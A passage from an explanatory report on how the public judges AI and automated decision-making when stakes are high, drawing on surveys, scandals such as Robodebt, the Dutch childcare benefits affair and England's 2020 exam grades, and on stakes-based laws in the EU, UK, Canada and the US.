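non-riders: 323 ÷ 950 = 34%

These are the same percentages that JD Power found. Riding probably does reassure some people, but this comparison can't show how many.

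Kothari, in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, reports that residents of cities where Waymo operates are more likely to accept driverless cars, while most people elsewhere remain sceptical. This comparison has a similar problem, because Waymo may have chosen cities where it expected a welcome. Its presence also isn't enough to win people over. Waymo operates in Los Angeles, but *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 county residents surveyed that spring doubted the safety of robotaxi services, and that only 5% had recently used one.

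People's opinion of an AI service and their interest in using it can move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that during 2026 Americans' impression of Waymo worsened while more of them considered using it. A person might dislike what robotaxis do to taxi drivers' jobs and still want a cheap ride home.

Robotaxis affect pedestrians who haven't chosen to ride in them, so it also matters whether people think the cars should be on the road. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) describes a poll in which Toronto residents would let Waymo test its cars in the city only with a human driver behind the wheel.

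### Weapons and other military AI

Few decisions have higher stakes than whom to kill in a war. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Three involved lethal force and three did not. In each set, the AI either supported a human decision, acted with a human in the loop, or acted autonomously.

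People supported the lethal uses less than the non-lethal ones, and their support fell as the AI became more autonomous. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Otherwise, respondents distinguished little between the uses, and Jungherr and colleagues describe the public as "conditionally permissive".

Respondents who saw AI in general as beneficial were more supportive of its military uses, and this belief predicted support better than anything else in the survey. This is consistent with people accepting AI more as they come to think it works well. But the survey did not vary how well the weapons performed, and someone can find AI useful for writing emails without thinking that it identifies soldiers accurately. Respondents who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and they suggest that some people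 may see military AI as a strategic necessity despite its risks.

Survey respondents who thought it morally unacceptable for machines to make life-and-death decisions without human control were less supportive of fully autonomous lethal force. This is to be expected, since the two questions are nearly the same. The more informative result is that the objection was not broadly linked to lower support across the six uses. People can apparently reject a weapon that kills by itself and still accept an AI that advises a commander, so improvements in accuracy may matter less to them than who gives the order.

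### Objections that survive proof of benefit

Many opponents of AI say that no evidence would change their minds. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of representative samples of Americans, in which between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most of these opponents gave answers that suggested a moral conviction, for example that they would object whatever the consequences.

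Even when most opponents of a use of AI are immovable, they can be a small part of the public, and most people can still be open to persuasion. If 44% of people oppose a use and more than half of them are immovable, between 22% and 44% of the public are never-switchers. If only 6% oppose it, the share is between 3% and 6%. So this research doesn't contradict Friis and Riley's finding that support grows a great deal as AI improves.

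People also object morally to AI when the stakes are low. In an early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses studied. These were legal AI, where a bad decision can ruin someone's life, AI companions, and AI-generated art, where a bad picture rarely hurts anyone.

The same research found that a single general attitude explained people's moral reactions to different uses better than separate concerns about each one. This is compatible with the large differences between uses in other surveys. A woman who dislikes AI may rate an AI judge and an AI tutor lower than her neighbour does, while she and her neighbour both rate the judge below the tutor.

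Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, studied why people find some uses of AI more acceptable than others. They asked 589 Americans about 100 uses and treatments of AI, and each person rated 12. For each one, participants indicated whether it was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. Together, the shares of people who selected each of these five qualities predicted a use's average acceptability very accurately.

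Better performance directly changes only some of the five qualities. A sentencing program that makes fewer mistakes is less risky and more beneficial, but it may seem just as unnatural, and there may still be nobody accountable for the sentence. If these qualities cause people's judgements, acceptance should rise as the program improves, then level off while the other objections remain. But whether people accept a use could also partly determine how they rate its qualities. Eriksson and colleagues planned to check for this by giving equal weight to the views of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it.

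### An experiment on AI judges and weapons

None of these studies measures both how much improvement people require before switching to AI for a grave decision and how many would never switch. Chan and Kurtis designed their experiment to measure both. Their May 2026 registration describes a planned survey of about 1,500 American adults and contains no results.

Each participant reads about either AI judges or autonomous weapons. The AI either acts alone or works with a human who authorises or can override each decision. Participants first say whether they would prefer the AI to the current human system if both produced the same outcomes. The AI's advantage then rises to 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Anyone who still refuses the AI sees advantages of 40%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

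Participants go through these steps separately for performance, equal treatment and cost. Performance means public safety for judges and military success for weapons, where protecting civilians replaces equal treatment. Someone who rejects every improvement on all three counts is a never-switcher in the strictest sense. Someone else might reject an AI judge no matter how much money it saved, but accept one that treated defendants more equally. Combining "better" and "cheaper" in one question, as Friis and Riley did, would hide that difference.

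The experiment should also help explain what human oversight does. Oversight partly substitutes for accuracy if it lowers the improvement that people require, and it resolves an objection that accuracy cannot if it reduces the number of never-switchers. Chan and Kurtis will also ask participants whether wrong decisions in their assigned field are reversible, and plan to test whether the answers predict participants' minimums. Because both fields have very high stakes, the main comparison cannot show how the minimum changes between trivial and serious decisions.

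To find out whether people will pay for their opinions, Chan and Kurtis set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against AI in the participant's field. A participant can leave the donation alone and receive a bonus of 75 cents, or give up the whole bonus to cancel or double the donation. But only one randomly chosen participant's decision will count. With 1,500 participants, giving up the bonus costs each of them an average of:

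$0.75 ÷ 1,500 = $0.0005

Even the chosen participant would pay only 75 cents to move $100, so the task can show which side people favour but can hardly distinguish a mild preference from a deep conviction.

### Stated improvements and real ones

These minimums are all answers to hypothetical questions, and people already live with risks that they call unacceptable. Half of the Korean participants would accept no more than about 1 death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, but the actual rate was 8.5. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times what half of the participants would accept. Liu and colleagues explain that people tolerate the danger because they need what cars provide. For the same reason, people might use driverless cars long before they are four or five times as safe. But people who tolerate a risk because they have no better way to get to work may not think it legitimate.

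Real improvement could also persuade people less than a survey suggests, because survey respondents are told how good the AI is, whereas the public has to find out. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take billions of miles of driving to establish how safe driverless cars are, and in the meantime people hear about crashes. The share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, which they attribute partly to widely reported deaths involving Uber and Tesla vehicles.

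People also care about how an error happens, which an error rate doesn't measure. Shariff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working. The other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. People preferred the first, although it was almost twice as likely to fail. They might react the same way to a driverless car that prevents many ordinary crashes but causes a few strange ones.

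Dietvorst and colleagues found that watching an AI make mistakes can also undo the effect of knowing that it is better. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the medical machine when they read that its record was much better than the doctor's. But patients in a real hospital would rarely see the two success rates side by side, and they would hear about the machine's failures.

Moral opposition may be a better guide to later behaviour than a stated safety requirement. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports a follow-up in which earlier participants returned after 75 or 573 days for a task they could use AI for. Those whose earlier moral opposition was one standard deviation stronger used AI 42% less, even though using it was to their advantage. But they were choosing a tool for themselves, and a person who avoids AI in her own work might still accept a court's use of it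 if she saw that fewer people were wrongly imprisoned as a result.

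## Opinion polls and systems in use

National polls can test whether the attitudes found in experiments are common in the wider population. Systems already in use show how people react when money, a university place or a ball game is at stake. But nobody assigned these systems at random, so it is harder to tell what caused the reactions.

### AI in American health care

In June 2026, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how they would feel "if their doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments". Of the respondents, 60% said they would be uncomfortable, 30% said they would be comfortable, and 10% were not sure, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pasquini 2026, *Appendix*). Discomfort was higher among adults under 30 (68%) than among those over 64 (57%).

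An earlier Pew survey of 11,004 adults, which IT-Online reported in 2023, also found 60% uncomfortable, but 39% comfortable, with a provider who "relied on" AI, which sounds like a larger role than using it. The apparent fall in comfort may come from the "not sure" answer, because the earlier figures leave only 1% for any other answer. The uncomfortable share did not fall, even though AI improved a great deal between the surveys. Patients may not have noticed the improvement, or it may not address their objection.

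Despite general discomfort with AI, people's views of it differ widely between tasks. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that 78% of respondents would let AI translate for a patient, including 26% who would allow it without human review. But 46% wanted AI kept out of insurance claim decisions entirely, and only 5% would let it make them alone. They conclude that openness depends on what is at stake.

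Stakes can't be the whole explanation, because insurance claims had less support than any of the other seven tasks, including diagnosis, even though a wrong diagnosis can kill a patient and an insurer can reverse a wrong refusal. Respondents may have suspected that an insurer would use AI to refuse more claims. Pew didn't ask how they felt about an insurer's human staff making the decision, so some of the 46% may distrust insurers whether or not they use AI.

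Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* reports a similar mixture of reasons. In May 2026, the company asked 1,000 people which tasks they would trust only to a human provider. Adjusting medicines came first (62.9%) and dietary advice last among the named tasks (31.8%), as one would expect if stakes mattered most. But more people reserved emotional support for humans (54.8%) than the interpretation of lab data and medical records (50.9%), although a misread lab result can be very dangerous. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* likewise describes Americans as comfortable with AI for dull or impersonal tasks such as proofreading, and less comfortable with it for diagnoses, taxes, finances and driving taxis.

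### Wanting a human as well

When polls offer a combination of human and AI, most people choose it. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whose reading of a medical scan they would rely on if AI had proved more accurate than humans. Of those surveyed, 81% wanted both, 14% only a human and 3% only AI.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, attributes the result to a lack of trust in AI. That explanation fits the 14% who preferred the less accurate reader, a preference that is algorithm aversion in the strict sense. The 81% are harder to interpret, because a patient could reasonably think that two readers catch more tumours than one, and the question did not mention that a doctor might overrule a correct reading or that a second reading might cost more. When Bigman and Gray made participants choose between a doctor and a much more accurate machine, most chose the machine.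 Some people who would accept AI alone if they had to choose may therefore appear in polls as supporters of human involvement.

In a Johns Hopkins University poll of 2,122 American adults, more than 73% wanted a legal right to interact with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). Support crossed party lines and included the people with the most positive views of AI.

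Such a right is compatible with extensive automation. A benefits office could let a program decide every claim and still employ clerks to talk to claimants. That would satisfy someone who wants a clerk to explain a refusal, but not someone who wants a person with the power to change it. The answers also don't show how many people would wait an extra month to see a human.

Pew also asked people how much say they thought they had in a provider's decision to use AI in their care. In the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026), 34% answered "not too much" and 20% "none", or 53% together after rounding. On a different question, 63% said they would like more say, while 21% were comfortable with what they had. These answers measure a lack of say over the use of AI, which can trouble even a patient who thinks the AI works well.

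### What people would delegate to an agent

Patients usually have AI chosen for them, but people who use AI agents choose what to delegate. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area. The main question was how much of the task respondents would want an AI system to do, supposing it could do all of it. Answers ran from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). These are the results for six of the areas:

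| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% |
| Workplace support | 1.96 | 11.1% |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 10.4% |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 10.0% |

Physical and mental health scored low, as expected if people are less willing to delegate when the stakes are high. But creative work, where failure usually does little harm, averaged 1.93, slightly below physical health. It also scored below personal finance, where a bad decision about savings can be costly. People who worried that AI would make life less fulfilling wanted less automation, which may explain the reluctance about creative work.

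Wheeler and colleagues also asked how much each task affected respondents' own long-term wellbeing or identity, and the wellbeing of people they cared about. Neither rating predicted how much automation people wanted once the analysis controlled for other factors, including trust in the agent. Each extra point of trust was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation. If people want less automation of serious tasks because they trust AI less with them, controlling for trust would hide the effect of stakes.

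Wheeler and colleagues describe the preferred arrangement as "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final decision. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. But only 8.8% of the usable written answers explicitly reserved a power such as review, approval or override, while 48.0% asked the AI to carry out a task or produce the result itself. The question was open-ended, so some people who wanted to approve decisions may not have mentioned it. The respondents were also unusually favourable to AI (61.9% viewed it positively), and people who wanted no AI for a task were not asked the written question.

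Workers have similarly mixed views on automating their own work. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks from their occupations. The workers first considered whether they enjoyed each task and whether automation might threaten their jobs. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted an AI system to do the task for them if it could do so completely. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged at least 4, and only 6.2% averaged 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free time for more valuable work.

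28% of the workers expressed fears or other negative feelings when asked how they imagined using AI at work. Among these workers, 45% doubted AI's accuracy or reliability, 23% feared for their jobs, and 16.3% mentioned AI's lack of human qualities. Better AI could reassure workers who doubt its accuracy or reliability, but it might alarm those who fear for their jobs.

The study's database included a credit analyst's task of assessing the risk of a loan. An analyst may gladly let AI do the calculations, but the applicant has no say in that choice and may object to it. High demand for automation among workers is therefore not evidence that the people they serve would accept it.

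### What people actually use AI for

A quarter of American adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). In the same survey, 60% were uncomfortable with their doctor using AI for diagnoses. The two figures add up to only 85%, so they could describe entirely different people. Someone in both groups could also be consistent, because she can ignore a chatbot's answer or take it to a doctor, but she may not know that her doctor's diagnosis came from AI.

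Use can also lag behind what people want. Shao and colleagues compared the workers' answers with use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of that use. Some of these workers may have lacked suitable tools, and some of the occupations may be small. Usage figures alone would still have badly underestimated these workers' interest in AI.

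Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, point out that most research on the subject measures intentions or reported use. They use "delegation" only for cases where someone bases an important decision on an AI's answer with little checking, comparison or thought. Skipping a doctor's appointment because of a chatbot's answer about a rash may meet that definition, but merely asking the chatbot does not. Few studies observe whether people act on the answers they get.

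In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing software. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

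Part of this change may come from users dropping out. Programmers who dislike the agent stop using it, so those left after hundreds of sessions are likely to be the ones who trusted it most, just as robotaxi riders may be people who already trusted the cars. Following the same users over time would separate learning from dropout. Learning to delegate is also less risky in software than in most fields, because programmers can test code before using it and usually restore an earlier version. A user who lets an agent edit files unsupervised may still want to approve every payment.

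Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, by 0.16 points on the five-point scale. This too could mean either that experience reassures people or that enthusiasts try AI first. Confidence that comes from experience may not be well founded. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, Rutgers' report on a survey of 5,154 adults in summer 2026, quotes the researcher Katherine Ognyanova as saying that using AI seems to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge.

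### Robodebt

Australians who received letters from the Robodebt scheme could not opt out of it, whereas dissatisfied users of AI agents can stop delegating. The government used the scheme between 2015 and 2019 to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual or other long-period figures. The program spread this income evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

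Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. The program calculates:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 per fortnight

She correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the program attributes A$1,000 in earnings to each of those fortnights and calculates that she owes money. Division alone was enough to produce this mistake, without artificial intelligence in the modern sense.

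The stakes were high for people with little money, and a royal commission later heard evidence linking the scheme to suicides. Recipients had some voice because they could send in payslips to correct the figures, but the burden of proof was on them and some of the payslips were years old. Early letters did not give the phone number of the team responsible. Officials used to examine discrepancies before claiming a debt. The scheme removed most of that work, which allowed the government to increase reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

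Appeals corrected some debts but did not change the method. From 2017, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled several times that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings in court, but it kept averaging. In a Federal Court case in November 2019, it conceded that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. By then the government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. It later repaid the money it had collected and agreed to pay compensation, but this could not undo years of distress. In its 2023 report, the royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal.

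### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly during the 2010s. They often demanded that parents repay a full year's benefit or more over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros and lost their homes or fell deep into debt. Authorities also took more than a thousand children of affected parents into care, though it is uncertain in how many cases the debts were the cause.

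From 2013, the tax administration used a self-learning program to score the risk that an application was wrong, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. An official examined the applications with the highest scores. But Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that this official received no information about why the program had given a high score. It is hard to see how the official could have checked the program's suspicions without that information.

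Parents struggled to find out what they had done wrong, and the courts gave them little help. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted the tax administration's view that the law required full repayment even for small mistakes. Compensation came years later, after many families had suffered losses that money could not reverse. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and that year the data protection authority fined the tax administration for processing nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

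The program helped choose whom officials investigated, but people demanded full repayment and judges upheld the demands. Officials also selected some groups of parents for investigation without using the program. Replacing it with an unbiased one would have spread the investigations more fairly but left the harsh repayment rule in place.

### England's exam grades in 2020

The government cancelled England's school exams in 2020 because of Covid-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. For most large classes, Ofqual's model used the rankings but not the estimated grades. It predicted a spread of grades from the school's past results and its students' earlier attainment, then assigned those grades in rank order.

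A brilliant student at a school that had rarely produced top grades could therefore miss out on a top grade, however good her work was. Students in classes too small for reliable statistics kept their teachers' generous estimates. Private schools had more small classes, so they benefited more. On 13 August, students learned that the model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' A-level grades, which university places depend on.

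Students had no say in the calculation and could appeal mainly through their schools, on narrow grounds. They protested outside the education ministry, some with signs abusing "the algorithm", and the government abandoned the model four days after publishing the results. Each student then received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. The grades were easy to change, but lost university places were harder to restore because some popular courses were already full.

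The protesters were right that the model treated individuals unfairly, but the teachers' grades that replaced it were not clearly more accurate. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose from about 25% in 2019 to 38% in 2020, a jump that better schooling can't explain. People accepted the teachers' grades much more readily, partly because the teachers knew the students and partly because nobody's grade went down. Esch and colleagues found that a favourable outcome raised acceptance more than any other factor they studied, and the change of policy gave one to a large share of the students.

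### Baseball's ball-strike challenges

Major League Baseball adopted an automated ball-strike challenge system for its 2026 season. A human umpire still judges whether each pitch passed through the strike zone, the area over the plate where a batter should be able to hit it. The batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call. Cameras track each pitch, and the stadium screen shows within seconds whether the ball touched the zone. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

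In this arrangement a human decides first and the machine is used to review that decision on appeal, which reverses the usual plan for human oversight. Nobody on the field can overrule the machine. The affected player decides when to appeal, and any correction comes before the next pitch, while almost all the harm can still be undone.

The league tried the system in 288 spring training games in 2025. Players made about four challenges a game and overturned 52% of the calls they challenged. Each challenge delayed the game by about 14 seconds on average. In the league's survey of fans at those games, 72% said the system had improved their experience. Minor leagues had earlier tried both challenges and a version in which the machine called every pitch, and players and fans generally preferred challenges.

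Players challenge only a few calls and choose the ones that look mistaken, so a success rate near one half overstates how often umpires are wrong overall. The preference for challenges over full automation may also have reasons other than valuing human judgement. Catchers are skilled at receiving a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike, and full automation would make that skill worthless. Fans may also enjoy the suspense of a challenge.

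### Objections to the error and objections to the machine

The four systems differ in nearly every respect that the experiments varied:

| | Robodebt | Dutch benefits | Exam grades | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Debt and distress | Debt and family breakdown | University places | A pitch, sometimes a game |
| Voice | Sending in old payslips | Little, without clear accusations | Teachers only | The player calls for a review |
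| Reversibility | Money back after years | Money back after years | New grades in days, some places lost | Correction in seconds |
| Human oversight | Mostly removed | An official without the reasons | Teachers ranked, the model graded | An umpire decides first |
| Response | Court defeat and inquiry | Government resigned | Protests, then reversal | Mostly welcome |

The contrast between baseball and the other cases fits the theory that people accept automation when little is at stake, but four cases are too few to rule out other explanations that fit equally well. Baseball's system is also more accurate, faster to correct and more open to the people it affects. Its calls can be checked against where the pitch went, whereas nobody can know what grade a student would have earned in a cancelled exam.

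A more useful test is to imagine people doing exactly what the program did. If Australian officials had averaged incomes with calculators, the debts would have been just as unlawful and the victims just as angry. In the Netherlands, officials and judges did enforce the rule that ruined families. These scandals are therefore poor evidence that people reject automation as such. Automation still contributed to the harm, because it let the Australian government repeat one mistake hundreds of thousands of times without an official examining each case.

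The exam grades are a harder case. A student whose grade was lowered because her school had done badly in earlier years would have had the same complaint if a committee, rather than an algorithm, had lowered it. She might have resented it less if the committee had read her essays first, but that would have been a different method. Her complaint resembles the fear that machines overlook what is unusual about a person, and here the fear was justified, because the model had no information about her work beyond her rank. An algorithm that assessed her essays might have met her objection without any human involvement.

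None of the three failures shows how people would react if they knew a program was making serious decisions lawfully and accurately. Some objections might disappear, but some people might still insist on a human. The Quinnipiac respondents who wanted only a human to read their scans, even after proof that AI was more accurate, suggest that such people exist but may be fairly few, at least in medicine.

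### Scandals and silence

Newspapers tend to investigate programs that ruin people's lives rather than those that pay the right benefit on time. Suppose a government runs 100 programs, ten of them make serious mistakes, and five of those ten become scandals. All five scandals will involve serious mistakes, whether the public would accept the other 90 programs or object to all of them on principle. Scandals are therefore good evidence of how automation fails, but poor evidence of how often it fails or how people judge it when it works.

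The other 90 programs can't be counted as accepted either, because people may not know when AI is being used. In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026), 16% of adults said that a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% did not know. Healthcare Dive reports that 71% of American hospitals, excluding federal and long-term care hospitals, used predictive AI in 2024, and that 72% of physicians surveyed in early 2026 used AI in their practice. These figures count hospitals and doctors, not patients, and many of the uses are administrative, so they don't show how many patients were wrong about whether AI was used in their care. But they make it likely that many people have had AI used in their care without knowing it.

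The number of complaints about a program depends on three things:

complaint rate = share who know about it × share of those who object × share of objectors who complain

Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide how urgently patients need an appointment. If 20% of patients know, 60% of those who know object, and 10% of the objectors complain, the rate is:

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.012

In an invented example, a hospital receives 12 complaints per thousand patients and might conclude that nearly everyone is content. But if the patients who don't know about the AI would feel the same way as those who do, about 600 per thousand would object. Counting complaints would not let the hospital distinguish this from real acceptance.

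Yam and colleagues found that 81% of Americans thought providers should tell patients when AI makes a diagnosis, and 56% wanted to be told even when it schedules an appointment. A hospital could measure whether patients accept AI ranking their appointment requests by telling a randomly chosen half about it before their appointments are set, and letting patients in both halves choose to have a person rank their requests instead. If the patients who were told chose a person much more often, then patients had not objected earlier partly because they did not know about the AI. The hospital could also tell some patients how accurate the AI and the staff are, which would help to distinguish people who fear mistakes from people who want a human regardless.

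## Laws that set thresholds by stakes

A hospital that uses AI to rank appointment requests can often choose whether to offer patients a person instead. Lawmakers and governments in Europe and North America have limited that choice for more serious decisions. Their rules sort decisions into categories by stakes and require more safeguards or a human decision-maker for the more serious categories.

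To compare the rules, suppose a woman with a spinal injury applies for a monthly disability benefit. A program reads her medical records and refuses her claim, and no official looks at it.

### Legal or similarly significant effects

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The refusal has a legal effect because it settles what the state owes the woman. The words "similarly significantly" extend the rule to private decisions, such as a bank turning down a loan application.

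The article allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. It sets stricter conditions for health data. The benefits office can use the woman's medical records in a fully automated decision only if she explicitly consents or if a law authorises the decision, includes safeguards and serves a substantial public interest. Unlike a bank, a government can pass such a law for its own programs.

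Article 22 describes a right, but it applies even if nobody invokes it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice read it as a prohibition in principle in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. The court had to decide whether the score was itself a decision or only preparation for the bank's decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which banks drew "strongly" on the scores and refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was poor. The court held that the score was an automated decision in those circumstances. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's main reason, that people would otherwise lose the article's protection whenever one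 company calculated the score and another acted on it.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) proposes amendments to the GDPR, but Article 22 remains in force in the EU, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22 with four new articles, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

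The test of stakes is almost the same, since a "significant decision" is still one with a legal or similarly significant effect. But an employer or lender can now generally let a program make such decisions alone, provided it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act doesn't specify when people can make representations, so a rejected applicant's first chance to speak may come after the rejection. Participants in the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues did not feel that speaking at that stage gave them much of a say.

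The stricter rule still applies to health records and other sensitive data, so the disability program needs much the same permission as in the EU. Whether the stricter rule applies therefore depends on the kind of data as well as the stakes. A bank can let a program refuse a family's mortgage based on their income, but a benefits office needs special grounds to automate even a small payment if the program uses one medical fact.

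The government can also change the threshold without passing another Act. With Parliament's approval, a minister can make regulations that specify which decisions count as similarly significant and what counts as meaningful human involvement.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, classifies AI systems by purpose. Euronews (2025) gives analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples of "high-risk" uses. The Act's list also includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, so it covers the disability program. A list is easier to apply than a general test of significance, but cruder, because it puts a program that awards a small supplement in the same category as one that decides a person's whole income.

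High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and record-keeping, and their makers must design them so that people can oversee them. The Act doesn't require a human to make each decision, so whether a program may refuse the woman on its own still depends on the GDPR.

These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products. The postponement became law in July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. So in December 2026 the GDPR protects the woman, but the high-risk requirements do not yet.

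### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government uses a graded scale. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts decisions into four levels by the size of their effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on ecosystems. It also describes how long the effects usually last and whether anyone can reverse them:

| Level | Impact | Typical effects | Who may decide |
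|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The program alone |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | The program alone |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A human makes the final decision |

A draft revision in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the division between Levels II and III. Guidance from May 2026 still ties the extent of human involvement to the level.

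That guidance accompanies the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that departments must complete to find a system's level. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% of those points puts a system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV.

The effects of the decision count for less than the descriptions of the levels suggest. Questions about impact carry 52 points and the question about the type of decision carries 8, while questions about data carry 55. Suppose a system scores the maximum for its impact and type of decision, and nothing for anything else:

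(52 + 8) ÷ 169 = 36%

That puts it at Level II, where the program may decide alone. A real system with such grave effects would score points elsewhere, such as for using personal data, but it would need about 26 more to reach Level III. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one, so a department that hasn't checked whether its mistakes can be undone may score lower than one that knows they can't.

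Safeguards can lower the level too. Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover measures such as audit trails, privacy protection and consultation. A department that earns at least 80% of these points can deduct 15% from its risk score. For a system with 95 risk points, the deduction changes the result:

without the deduction: 95 ÷ 169 = 56%, Level III

with the deduction: 95 × 0.85 ÷ 169 = 48%, Level II

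Good safeguards can therefore remove the need for a human to make the final decision.

The disability program could fall above or below the threshold. It would gain points for affecting people with disabilities, and the result would depend largely on whether the department treated a late payment as a reversible harm.

### High-impact AI in American agencies

The US Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) classifies federal agencies' AI as "high-impact" when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including parole, medical diagnosis and eligibility for federal benefits.

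An agency must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. It must also offer people a timely human review and an appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI.

The Federation of American Scientists describes the memo as more flexible than the Biden administration guidance it replaced. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations, and small pilot projects are exempt. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so the woman could not enforce it in court, although other laws may entitle her to appeal.

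Its definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Article 22 and its British replacement cover automated processing of personal data whether or not it involves AI.

Canada's position lies between these. Its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes simple rule-based systems in the directive's scope if they replace human judgement, but excludes those that only automate calculations. Robodebt, which officials might have defended as arithmetic, also replaced their judgement about whether a difference in reported income proved a debt.

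### Machines that may approve but not refuse

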